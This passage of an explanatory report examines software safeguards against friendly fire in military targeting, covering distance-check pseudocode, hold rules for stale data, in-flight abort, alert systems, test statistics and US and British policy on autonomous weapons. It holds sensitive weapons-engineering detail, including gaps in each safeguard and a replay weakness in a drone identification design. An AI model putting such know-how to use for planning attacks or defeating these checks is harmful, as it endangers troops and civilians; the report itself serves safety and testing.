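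A distance check can also catch some labelling errors. Suppose a drone detects a friendly vehicle 600 metres from its last reported position, and the tracking software creates a separate, unlabelled track for it. A rule that checks only the target's label would not block a shot at that track. A distance check that blocks fire within 1,100 metres of the vehicle's last reported position would stop the shot.

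### One check in pseudocode

The check below returns one of three results. BLOCK means a known friendly unit may be too close, HOLD means the software lacks something it needs, and NO CONFLICT FOUND means the engagement can move on to the next rule.

```
check(target, weapon, roster, link):

    if any of these is missing:
        target.position, target.error,
        weapon.effect, weapon.flight_time
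            return HOLD

    result = NO CONFLICT FOUND

    if link is not confirmed as working:
        result = HOLD

    for each unit in roster:
        if unit.position or unit.error is missing,
        or unit.fix_time is missing or in the future:
            result = HOLD
            go to next unit

        age    = time_now - unit.fix_time
        speed  = unit.top_speed, or 30 m/s if missing
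        margin = target.error + unit.error
        R = weapon.effect + margin
            + speed * (age + weapon.flight_time)

        if distance(target.position, unit.position) <= R:
            return BLOCK

    return result
```

The software holds fire by default when an input is missing. If the missing input is speed, however, it assumes a fast vehicle and draws a larger zone. After a HOLD, the software keeps checking the other units, because an officer who may override a HOLD needs to know if there is also a BLOCK.

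It matters most that the program takes its list of friendly units from a roster of the units known to be in the area, rather than from the display. If it used the display, a unit that had disappeared from the picture would not be on the list, and the check would pass. With a roster, the program can detect the missing unit because it is listed without a position.

With this protection in place, one patrol that keeps radio silence would stop every gun in the sector from firing. A commander can avoid this by drawing a no-fire area around the patrol's planned route and setting the software to use that instead, which works as long as the patrol stays inside the area.

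### Old data and broken links

The protected zone grows as a report ages. After 20 minutes without a new report, the zone around the vehicle in the example would have a radius of 12.5 kilometres. Once a report reaches a certain age, therefore, the software has to stop calculating the zone and prompt a person to find the unit by other means.

Modern War Institute's *Coalition Fires Quick-Reference (AXS/ASCA/CDS)* (2025), a fictional character's laminated card, illustrates how a gun unit might apply such rules to fire missions from Polish and British allies. It is not doctrine. In its scenario, the American artillery software shows a coloured banner for each imported mission. Green means fire, amber means convert the coordinates again, and red means reject the mission and read the position out by radio. If a mission waits in the queue for more than 60 seconds, the operator stores it and tries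 again later. If the data link fails, the crews switch to voice, and must identify the target and check with neighbouring units before they fire.

Two of these rules could mislead an operator. The green banner confirms only that the coordinates are in the right format, but the card defines it as "fire". A stored mission that was safe when it arrived may be dangerous when the operator sends it again, because friendly vehicles keep moving, so every retry needs a new distance check.

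The card also wrongly gives the precision of an eight-digit grid reference as 100 metres, when the correct figure is 10. Software that took its error margin from the card would draw zones that were slightly too large. If the card overstated the precision instead, the zones would lose part of their margin without anyone noticing.

An uncrewed weapon needs instructions in advance for what to do if jamming cuts its link. *AI Safety*, a plan for the US Navy (Lewis 2019), proposes that the commander judge the risk beforehand. If unsupervised attacks would be too dangerous, the weapon can return to a set location or take up a secondary mission. Lewis also recommends matching the degree of autonomy to the situation. The Aegis system's Auto Special mode can engage without human intervention, while other modes require human approval. A hold rule could switch such a system from automatic firing to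 a mode that requires approval whenever the picture of friendly forces deteriorates.

### A second check before release

An approved target can become unsafe before the weapon is released. If an officer takes two minutes to approve an attack after the distance check, the vehicle in the example can travel another 1,200 metres, so the radius would have to be 2,300 metres. Repeating the check just before release keeps the radius at 1,100 metres, provided that the position reports from friendly forces are no older than they were at the first check.

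The repeated check should also use new data. Small Wars Journal warns that a wrong label inside an AI system can spread across sensor networks and command chains before a person can stop it. Any correction must reach all the same systems. If a launcher relies on a copy of the target data saved at approval, it will repeat the check with the old label.

A rule can also require several approvals. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes software that encodes the rules of engagement and the commander's intent as executable clauses. For the most sensitive kinds of attack, it authorises force only if every designated officer's separately administered "legal interlock" returns "allow". No armed force appears to have fielded the software.

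Requiring several interlocks to allow an attack is meant to stop one compromised component from authorising force, and it should do that well. It protects much less against errors in the common operating picture, because interlocks that use the same wrong track can all allow the same attack. Each extra interlock can also block a legitimate attack. If three interlocks each wrongly and independently block 5 per cent of legitimate attacks, together they block about 14 per cent.

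### Aborting a weapon in flight

Some missiles and drones, unlike ordinary artillery shells, can turn away or destroy themselves after launch. The ability to abort reduces the movement allowance. If the software keeps checking during the flight and the weapon can turn away up to 5 seconds before impact, the last check has to allow for only 5 more seconds of flight. With a 60-second-old report, the radius falls from 1,100 to 850 metres.

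*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), an early proposal for such rules, gives an autonomous weapon a list of "switches". A "forbidden" switch prevents attacks that the laws of war or the rules of engagement do not permit, and a "mistaken-abort" switch works in flight. In the paper's example, a missile heading for what appears to be a man planting a bomb detects that the target is a toddler playing marbles, and aborts. The weapon would keep rechecking its authorisation until it hit the target or gave up.

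The example requires a very capable sensor on the missile. A simpler abort relies on new outside information, such as a friendly position report sent to the weapon over a data link. Jamming can cut that link, so designers have to choose whether a weapon that loses contact continues its attack or aborts. The list also contains switches that start an attack, for instance on anyone who takes hostile action. Designers would have to decide which switch takes precedence when a friendly unit has fired by mistake.

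A human order to abort often comes too late. In the Red Sea, the battle watch captain gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on air power, credits the second jet's escape to its crew, who saw the missile and manoeuvred to defeat it.

### What large zones cost

Protected zones also protect any enemy inside them. Suppose 20 friendly units are scattered at random over a square with sides of 10 kilometres. If zones may overlap, and ignoring the edges, the share of the square in which the software blocks fire is:

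share blocked = 1 − e^(−20πR² ÷ 100), with R in kilometres

The table uses the same shell and vehicles as before.

| Age of friendly reports | Protected radius | Share of the area blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Movement ignored | 200 m | 2% |
| 2 seconds | 520 m | 16% |
| 60 seconds | 1,100 m | 53% |
| 5 minutes | 3,500 m | More than 99% |

The guns can hardly fire when reports are five minutes old. Fresher reports make the rule both safe and usable, but the gain is limited because the shell's 30 seconds in the air add 300 metres to the safety distance however fast the network is.

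The most urgent targets are often enemies attacking friendly troops at close range, so a rule that blocks fire within a set radius of friendly troops blocks it where they need it most. An enemy who knows about the rule also has a reason to stay close. A commander can accept more risk and allow fire inside the radius, ideally after the troops near the target have confirmed their position by voice.

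Keeping friendly forces apart also limits tactics in air defence. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that the danger of friendly fire was the main constraint on using fighters and air-defence missiles in the same area, and that a reliable way to prevent it could make new tactics possible. Closer cooperation does not necessarily lead to more accidents. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Admiral Edmund Giambastiani of US Joint Forces Command told lawmakers that air and ground forces interacted much more in the 2003 invasion of Iraq than in 1991, yet there were fewer friendly-fire incidents. But the 2003 force was much smaller, so the comparison does not show how much the risk per unit fell.

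### What gets past the rules

Every rule leaves a gap, and some of the gaps overlap:

| Rule | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|
| No-fire areas and corridors | A friendly unit that has left its area, or whose area nobody entered |
| Positive identification | A friendly unit with a false hostile label |
| Distance check | A friendly unit on neither the roster nor the picture, such as an allied militia |
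| Hold on old data or a broken link | A recent report with a false position |
| Second check before release | An error in the data that both checks use |
| Abort in flight | A change after the last moment at which the weapon can turn away |

All of these rules leave a gap for self-defence. Rules of engagement normally let troops protect themselves, so designers tend to include an exception for emergencies, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were in one. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes the same weakness in the protection of hospitals. A US strike hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and the Saudi-led coalition hit several hospitals in Yemen, although the hospitals had reported their positions and were on the No Strike List. The US strike was made in defence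 of troops on the ground and was "dynamic", meaning that the target came up too late for normal planning. Most of the strikes in Yemen were also dynamic.

These cases support automatic checks, because software can search a list just as quickly in an emergency, when hurried planners may skip it. Such a check would help only if the crew had entered the coordinates of the building they were actually attacking.

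Some armies aim automatic responses at the source of enemy shells. A "critical friendly zone" marks an important friendly position, and when radar detects artillery fire coming into it, the system generates a fire mission against the guns. Despite its name, the zone does not block fire. Nobody can clear the aim point in advance because the guns' future location is unknown. A distance check at the moment of firing may then be the only automatic protection for a friendly unit near the guns.

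The rules can also protect an enemy by mistake. A captured transmitter, or one of the "ghost" icons that American testers saw in 2014, would create a no-fire zone with a radius of 1,100 metres where there are no friendly troops, shielding everything within nearly four square kilometres. In air defence, this could leave an attacker unopposed. Early reports from Tower 22 described this danger, but the later investigation did not support them.

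### Systems that warn or block

The most detailed public account of an automated warning is *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003), from the American research institute SRI International. It describes an "Execution Assistant" for army units of up to several hundred people. The program received the unit's plan in machine-readable form, the satellite-derived positions of all friendly members, sensor tracks of everyone else, and requests for artillery fire.

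When someone requested fire on a target near friendly troops, the program warned the requester and asked for confirmation. If the requester confirmed, the program sent a message to the rest of the force, and anyone close to the target got a warning from their own assistant. The people at risk could then take cover or object over the radio, which a check only at the gun would not let them do.

The other danger was friendly units getting too close to each other. A simple distance rule produced far too many alerts, because friendly units are nearly always within range of one another's weapons. The developers used the unit boundaries in the plan instead. Two units inside their own boundaries caused no alert, even if they were within range of each other's weapons, but a unit that strayed into its neighbour's area did.

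Wilkins and colleagues tested the program against a detailed military simulation. The main scenario lasted 13.5 hours. Its last 90 minutes ran in full detail and generated more than 45,000 events.

| Headquarters | All alerts | Friendly-fire alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 78 | 9 |
| Company | 36 | 4 |
| Platoon | 7 | 0 |

The developers and their military experts judged that the program had caught every important situation. They considered fewer than 10 per cent of its alerts unwanted, and no alerts in the highest-priority class, which included friendly fire. Alerts appeared within 2 seconds, while the requirement was 5. In one case, a platoon had wandered a kilometre from its route. The program alerted the platoon's company at 7.58, and at 8.05 it sent a friendly-fire warning to both the company and the battalion because the platoon was now close to a neighbouring unit.

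Wilkins and colleagues did not have independent judges. Their simulation also cannot show what tired soldiers would do with the warnings. The battalion received 73 of its 78 alerts in the last 90 minutes, or one every 74 seconds on average. To limit alerts, the program suppressed repeated friendly-fire alerts about the same unit for two minutes, in which a vehicle at 10 metres per second can drive 1,200 metres. The results do not separate warnings about planned fire from those about straying units.

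The program treated friendly positions as precise and trustworthy. It assumed that everyone had a working receiver and radio, and the headquarters shared one picture. The test shows that software can find dangers in good data without overwhelming its users, but not how well it works when a friendly unit is missing from the data. The program also could not detect a unit that was inside its own boundary but facing the wrong way.

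Software can also route friendly aircraft out of the way instead of blocking the shot. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed the ASTARTE program with the US Army and Air Force from 2021. Defence Connect's *US software trialled to deconflict the modern battlefield* reports that in a simulated battle, the ASTARTE software planned flight paths that avoided enemy fire as well as friendly missiles, artillery fire and other aircraft. This reduces the need to close large areas of airspace, but the software needs data on each shot before the gun fires, which is difficult to provide when troops are defending themselves.

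Companies sell warning systems for smaller units. The Israeli firm SafeShoot makes Green Shield to prevent friendly fire among ground troops. According to Shephard Media's *Friendly fire avoidance system spreads to combat air platforms*, the firm was extending it to combat helicopters and armed drones but would not say whether the Israeli military was evaluating it. The need for such a system is plausible, but the claim that it prevents friendly fire comes from the seller, and there are no published error rates.

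In 2026, FSG-A published a drone network design online, intended for the Swedish armed forces. The design has no named author, and nothing confirms that anyone has fielded it. Each drone would broadcast a 27-byte message every two seconds containing its identity, position, heading, status and an authentication code. The software would check for friendly drones before every strike. FSG-A argues that an enemy without the network's key cannot fake the message.

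But an enemy might record a genuine message and send it again. The listed contents don't include a timestamp, so unless the authentication code covers one, a receiver could mistake an old position for a current one. The regular broadcasts would also help an enemy locate the drones, and the check would still miss soldiers without a transmitter.

Public sources for 2025 and 2026 mainly describe designs, scenarios and purchases. No armed force appears to have published how often an automatic block stopped an attack on friendly troops, or how often it wrongly stopped an attack on the enemy.

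### Letting machines wait

Lewis proposes that an uncrewed system wait and move closer before it fires, which it can do because no crew is at risk. His example is troops who fire in supposed self-defence and kill civilians. Brookings applies the idea to friendly fire and recommends designs that expose machines to danger before people.

Suppose a drone is 3 kilometres from an unidentified vehicle and flies to within 1 kilometre at 20 metres per second, which takes 100 seconds. The vehicle then appears three times as wide in the camera's image. In that time, a friendly unit that reports its position once a minute has sent at least one update, so waiting improves the distance check as well as the image.

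Flying drones closer to unidentified vehicles before deciding whether to fire can prevent far more attacks on friendly forces than the number of drones lost. Suppose 50 of 100 unidentified vehicles are friendly, the enemy shoots down one in five drones that approach its vehicles, and the closer look prevents 90 per cent of mistaken attacks. Compared with firing at all 100 vehicles, the army loses 10 drones and avoids 45 attacks on its own side.

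Lewis also disputes the assumption that caution makes a force less effective. He reports that special operations forces in Afghanistan reviewed their targeting to reduce civilian casualties, and afterwards harmed fewer civilians and succeeded in more of their missions. He gives no figures, and those forces could often choose when to attack.

A drone that defends others has less freedom to wait, because an unidentified vehicle may be about to fire on a friendly platoon. A small attack drone may also run out of battery before it can identify the vehicle. Moving closer does not always help, because two T-72s on opposite sides look as alike from 1 kilometre as from 3 unless the friendly crew has marked theirs in a way the drone's sensor can detect.

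## Testing whether the safeguards work

To test whether a safeguard protects friendly units, a military has to measure how often the shared picture is wrong about them. A US task force wrote standard measures for this in the early 2000s while trying to give every air-defence unit one consistent picture of the sky.

### Scoring the picture

SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines eight measures. They compare the tracks a unit could display with the objects actually in the air. Five matter most for friendly fire:

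| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The share of real objects that have at least one track |
| Clarity | The number of tracks per tracked object, and the share of tracks with no object behind them |
| Continuity | How often an object's track number changes, and how long it keeps one number |
| Position accuracy | The typical distance between a track and its object |
| Correct identity | The share of tracked objects that have a right label and no wrong one |

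The other three count tracked objects with any identity at all, objects with contradictory identities, and tracks that all units hold in the same form.

Take ten friendly aircraft and a display with twelve tracks:

| Aircraft | Tracks | Identity score |
|---|---|---|
| Five | One each, labelled friendly | Correct |
| One | One, labelled unknown | Not identified |
| One | One, labelled hostile | Incorrect |
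| One | Two, labelled friendly and unknown | Correct |
| One | Two, labelled friendly and hostile | Ambiguous |
| One | None | Not counted |
| No aircraft | One false track | Not counted |

Nine of the ten aircraft have a track, and six of those nine count as correctly identified:

completeness = 9 ÷ 10 = 90 per cent

correct identity = 6 ÷ 9 = 67 per cent

The identity score leaves out the aircraft with no track, so it does not fall when a friendly aircraft disappears from the picture. It also counts the aircraft with both a friendly and an unknown track as correct, although a crew might fire at the unknown track. Only the clarity measure reflects that duplicate. Neither percentage shows that only five of the ten aircraft have a single track with the right label.

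Averages over time can hide short errors. If ten friendly aircraft fly for ten hours and the software labels one of them hostile for a minute, the identity score is still 99.98 per cent. An error that short can be long enough to cause a shootdown, because the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had only about a minute to decide.

Agreement between displays is a poor measure of accuracy, because every unit could label the same friendly jet hostile. The task force's default tolerance was also loose. Two units could differ by up to 20,000 feet on an aircraft's altitude and still count as agreeing.

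All these scores depend on knowing where the aircraft really were. When an exercise lacks instruments to record this, the SIAP System Engineering Task Force suggests comparing units' pictures with one another or checking each picture for consistency over time. Neither method can detect a persistent error that all the units share. False tracks are especially hard to count when airliners outside the exercise are flying nearby, because a track that matches no aircraft in the exercise may still represent a real one.

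### How many clean trials are enough

A test without a single mistaken attack may only mean that the test was short. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
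|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that a system attacks friendly units in fewer than one encounter in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without such an attack. If one occurs, the test requires about 47,000 trials in total.

Live flying cannot provide enough sorties to show that friendly fire is rare. The 2013 trial of Mode 5 IFF off the US East Coast involved 272 sorties. Even if these had been independent trials with no misidentifications, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would have been about 1 in 90 sorties. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition sorties. To show with the same confidence that a corrected Patriot had a lower rate, the coalition would have had to fly about 61,500 sorties without Patriot shooting down a friendly aircraft, about 50% more than it flew in the war's first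 30 days.

Simulations can run 30,000 times overnight, but the runs are not 30,000 independent trials. Say engineers build 100 scenarios and run each one 300 times with small random changes. Runs of one scenario share its terrain, equipment and assumptions, so they tend to succeed or fail together. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same scenario, a standard correction gives:

effective trials = 30,000 ÷ (1 + 299 × 0.1) ≈ 970

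The upper bound is then about 1 in 320 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the scenario alone determined the result, there would be only 100 effective trials, and the bound would be about 1 in 33.

Running a simulation more times does not reveal failures that nobody modelled. If a simulated targeting pod could see infrared strobes, the procedure used over Zabul in 2014 would have looked safe in every run. Simulated Patriot radars that did not interfere with each other would never have produced the ghost tracks of 2003. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force expected most simulations to need calibration against live results or against tests that feed simulated signals to real equipment. Calibration helps with failures that occur in those tests, but rare failures often do not occur in them.

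Testers can learn more from a small number of trials by causing rare failures on purpose. If an aircraft's transponder fails on 2 per cent of flights and the data link is independently down 5 per cent of the time, both fail together on one flight in 1,000. If testers switch off both and the crew or software holds fire in all 300 trials, the upper bound on the probability of a mistaken attack under those conditions is 1 per cent. The upper bound on mistaken attacks from this double failure is then 1 in 100,000 flights, which would otherwise take 300,000 trials without a mistaken attack to show.

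The result depends on the two failure rates and covers only that one route. If a common cause, such as a mountain, cuts the link in half the cases where the transponder fails, the bound worsens to 1 in 10,000.

### What live exercises have published

Bold Quest, a multinational exercise series led by the US Joint Staff, brings together aircraft, ground troops and identification equipment from many countries, which makes it the obvious place to measure how often allies misidentify one another. But public accounts mostly list the participants and the systems they connected, and misidentification rates from successive exercises do not appear to have been published.

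Performance figures for the shared picture need not stay secret. *The Single Integrated Air Picture*, a US Marine Corps paper by Masinsin, tabulates the completeness, clarity, commonality and identification performance of the joint air-defence system. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, also published the faults it found in the 2013 IFF trial and in the Army's tracking software a year later. The task force wanted units to use the same definitions in simulations, laboratory tests and exercises so that they could compare the results. Unlike a list of participating countries, comparable results can show whether the picture has improved since the previous year.

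### What the rules require

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have reissued the directive by November 2026, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

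The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires hardware and software checks, followed by realistic tests, and developers must test again after later changes. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

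Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, are exempt from that senior review. So are supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. This second exemption generally covers Patriot and Aegis, the kinds of system with the best-documented friendly-fire cases. They would not normally need the senior review, but they still have to pass the tests.

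The 2023 revision changed little of substance. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible and also a co-author of the automation bias experiments, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. The revision's main practical addition was a clearer review procedure.

Software that only recommends targets is the larger gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the directive does not cover tools that analyse intelligence, propose targets or rank courses of action, and they want the Pentagon to add them. The directive's test is whether a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this test could already apply to software, but that officials apply it to drones and munitions.

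The CSIS definition would cover software that commands weapons without a person's approval. A tool like Maven, whose users approve each target, would still fall outside it because it does not engage anything by itself. Of the two proposals, only the broader one would bring a wrong entry on a target list under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite.

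British policy has a wider scope. The defence ministry's JSP 936, published in November 2024, applies to AI across the ministry, including software that advises people, and requires teams to assess and test it throughout its life. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI call for testing within well-defined uses, but leave most of that testing to national procedures. Neither these documents nor the US directive appears to set a maximum rate of mistaken attacks on friendly forces. Without such a limit, testers can report how often a system makes this mistake but have no agreed threshold for rejecting it.

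Wider international rules are weaker still. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, relaying a Washington Post report, says that in UN negotiations in 2026 the two countries had several safeguards removed from a draft on autonomous weapons. The deleted text would have required systems to work "predictably" and "reliably", and a person to verify AI-selected targets.

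### Who is left to do the testing

In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, but DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results independently to Congress. With half the staff, it will find it harder to notice when a service has left difficult conditions out of a test.

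In an internal memo in September 2025, the US Army's chief technology officer rated an early version of Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's prototype command system, very high risk. The memo warned that the Army could not control which users saw what, monitor what they did or verify that the software was secure. The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of the normal process for finding and fixing such problems. Anduril, which led the work, called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform.

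The memo concerned security and did not report a friendly-fire risk, but an intruder who can alter the data can delete a friendly unit from the picture or move it. Without a record of users' actions, investigators could not tell tampering from a software fault. The replies are reasonable, since an early memo that leads to repairs is a sign of a working review, but outsiders need later test results to know whether the repairs worked.

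KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a broader check by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, among them tools that identify targets. Four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

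Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. A team that has looked for risks should find some, so that figure is less alarming than it seems. The lack of monitoring matters more for friendly fire, because the ratio of friends to enemies and the equipment in use both change after a system leaves the test range. The GAO also found that the division that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

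The June 2026 memorandum calls for rapid adoption of AI, but also for standard test methods within 120 days and, if money is available, a test range for national security AI. The methods may remain classified.

Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones puts more weight on speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also reuse one another's test results, and can grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Reusing results avoids waste if the conditions are the same. But many identification failures arise in the connections between systems, so a launcher that passed its tests on one network may fail to receive friendly labels on another. A new network should therefore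 count as a material change.

### Proposals for better tests

A Small Wars Journal article proposes giving red teams, which try to make a system fail, formal authority to block its deployment. According to the article, programme managers can currently acknowledge a red team's findings and still field the system as an "acceptable risk". Patriot's history supports the proposal, because the Army took the system to war in 2003 with a classification fault that operational tests had already revealed.

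An obvious objection to red-team testing is that it delays deployment. The article replies that a few weeks of testing take less time than the months-long halt that would follow an attack on an ally. This holds only if the red team finds the fault that would have caused the attack, and the calculations above show that a short test can easily miss it. Delay can also endanger soldiers. Those at Tower 22 had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, and they might have been just as exposed if a red team had held back such a weapon because of a rare identification fault.

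Blocking only some of a system's functions would often be better than blocking the whole system. If a system fails its tests with the IFF link down, commanders could field it with automatic firing disabled until the developers correct the fault. The red team would still need a pass mark set in advance. Without one, its veto would depend on how cautious its members are, and developers would not know what standard to meet.

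Tests with degraded links and allied equipment are the best justified, because they reproduce conditions that recur in the documented attacks. A Small Wars Journal article recommends testing every targeting system with jammed or false sensor data, outdated positions, and vehicles from NATO members, other partners and captured stocks. These tests would also expose models whose training data lack allied vehicles. The article acknowledges that suitable data are expensive to collect.

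The number of combinations also makes testing difficult. Ten countries make 45 pairs. Testing each pair with its data link working, delayed and cut gives 135 combinations, and 300 clean trials of each would come to 40,500, more than any exercise could fly. Laboratories that connect the real equipment of several countries could run most of them, and live exercises could then concentrate on the combinations that did worst. CSIS also wants units to use new targeting software in training from the start, which would add trials at little extra cost if someone records the errors.

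Recording errors is the least developed part of testing the safeguards. Rasmussen noted that mission recorders already make it easier to establish who hit whom. For AI-enabled systems, Small Wars Journal proposes logs that nobody can alter, covering the sensor data and the model's inputs. It also proposes giving commanders clear authority to switch off a misbehaving model. An order to do so is useful only if the unit has practised working without the model.

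Testers would learn much more from recording near misses as well as attacks. If software labelled a friendly unit hostile in one encounter out of 1,000, and one in 50 of those errors led to an attack, 10,000 encounters would produce about ten wrong labels, but there would be an 82 per cent chance of no attack at all. A force that counted only attacks would probably conclude that the system was safe. It would have no warning of faults like the one in the US Navy's IFF connections, which officials acknowledged across the fleet only after the *Gettysburg* had shot down a jet.

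Armed forces have good reason to hesitate over publishing such data. An enemy could learn which conditions cause the software to make errors. To reduce that risk, a force could publish the number of wrong labels, near misses and attacks, together with the number of encounters, and keep the technical causes secret. It could share the details in confidence with allies who fly or drive within range of these systems. Crews may also hide near misses if reports lead to punishment, so protecting those who report honest mistakes would help.
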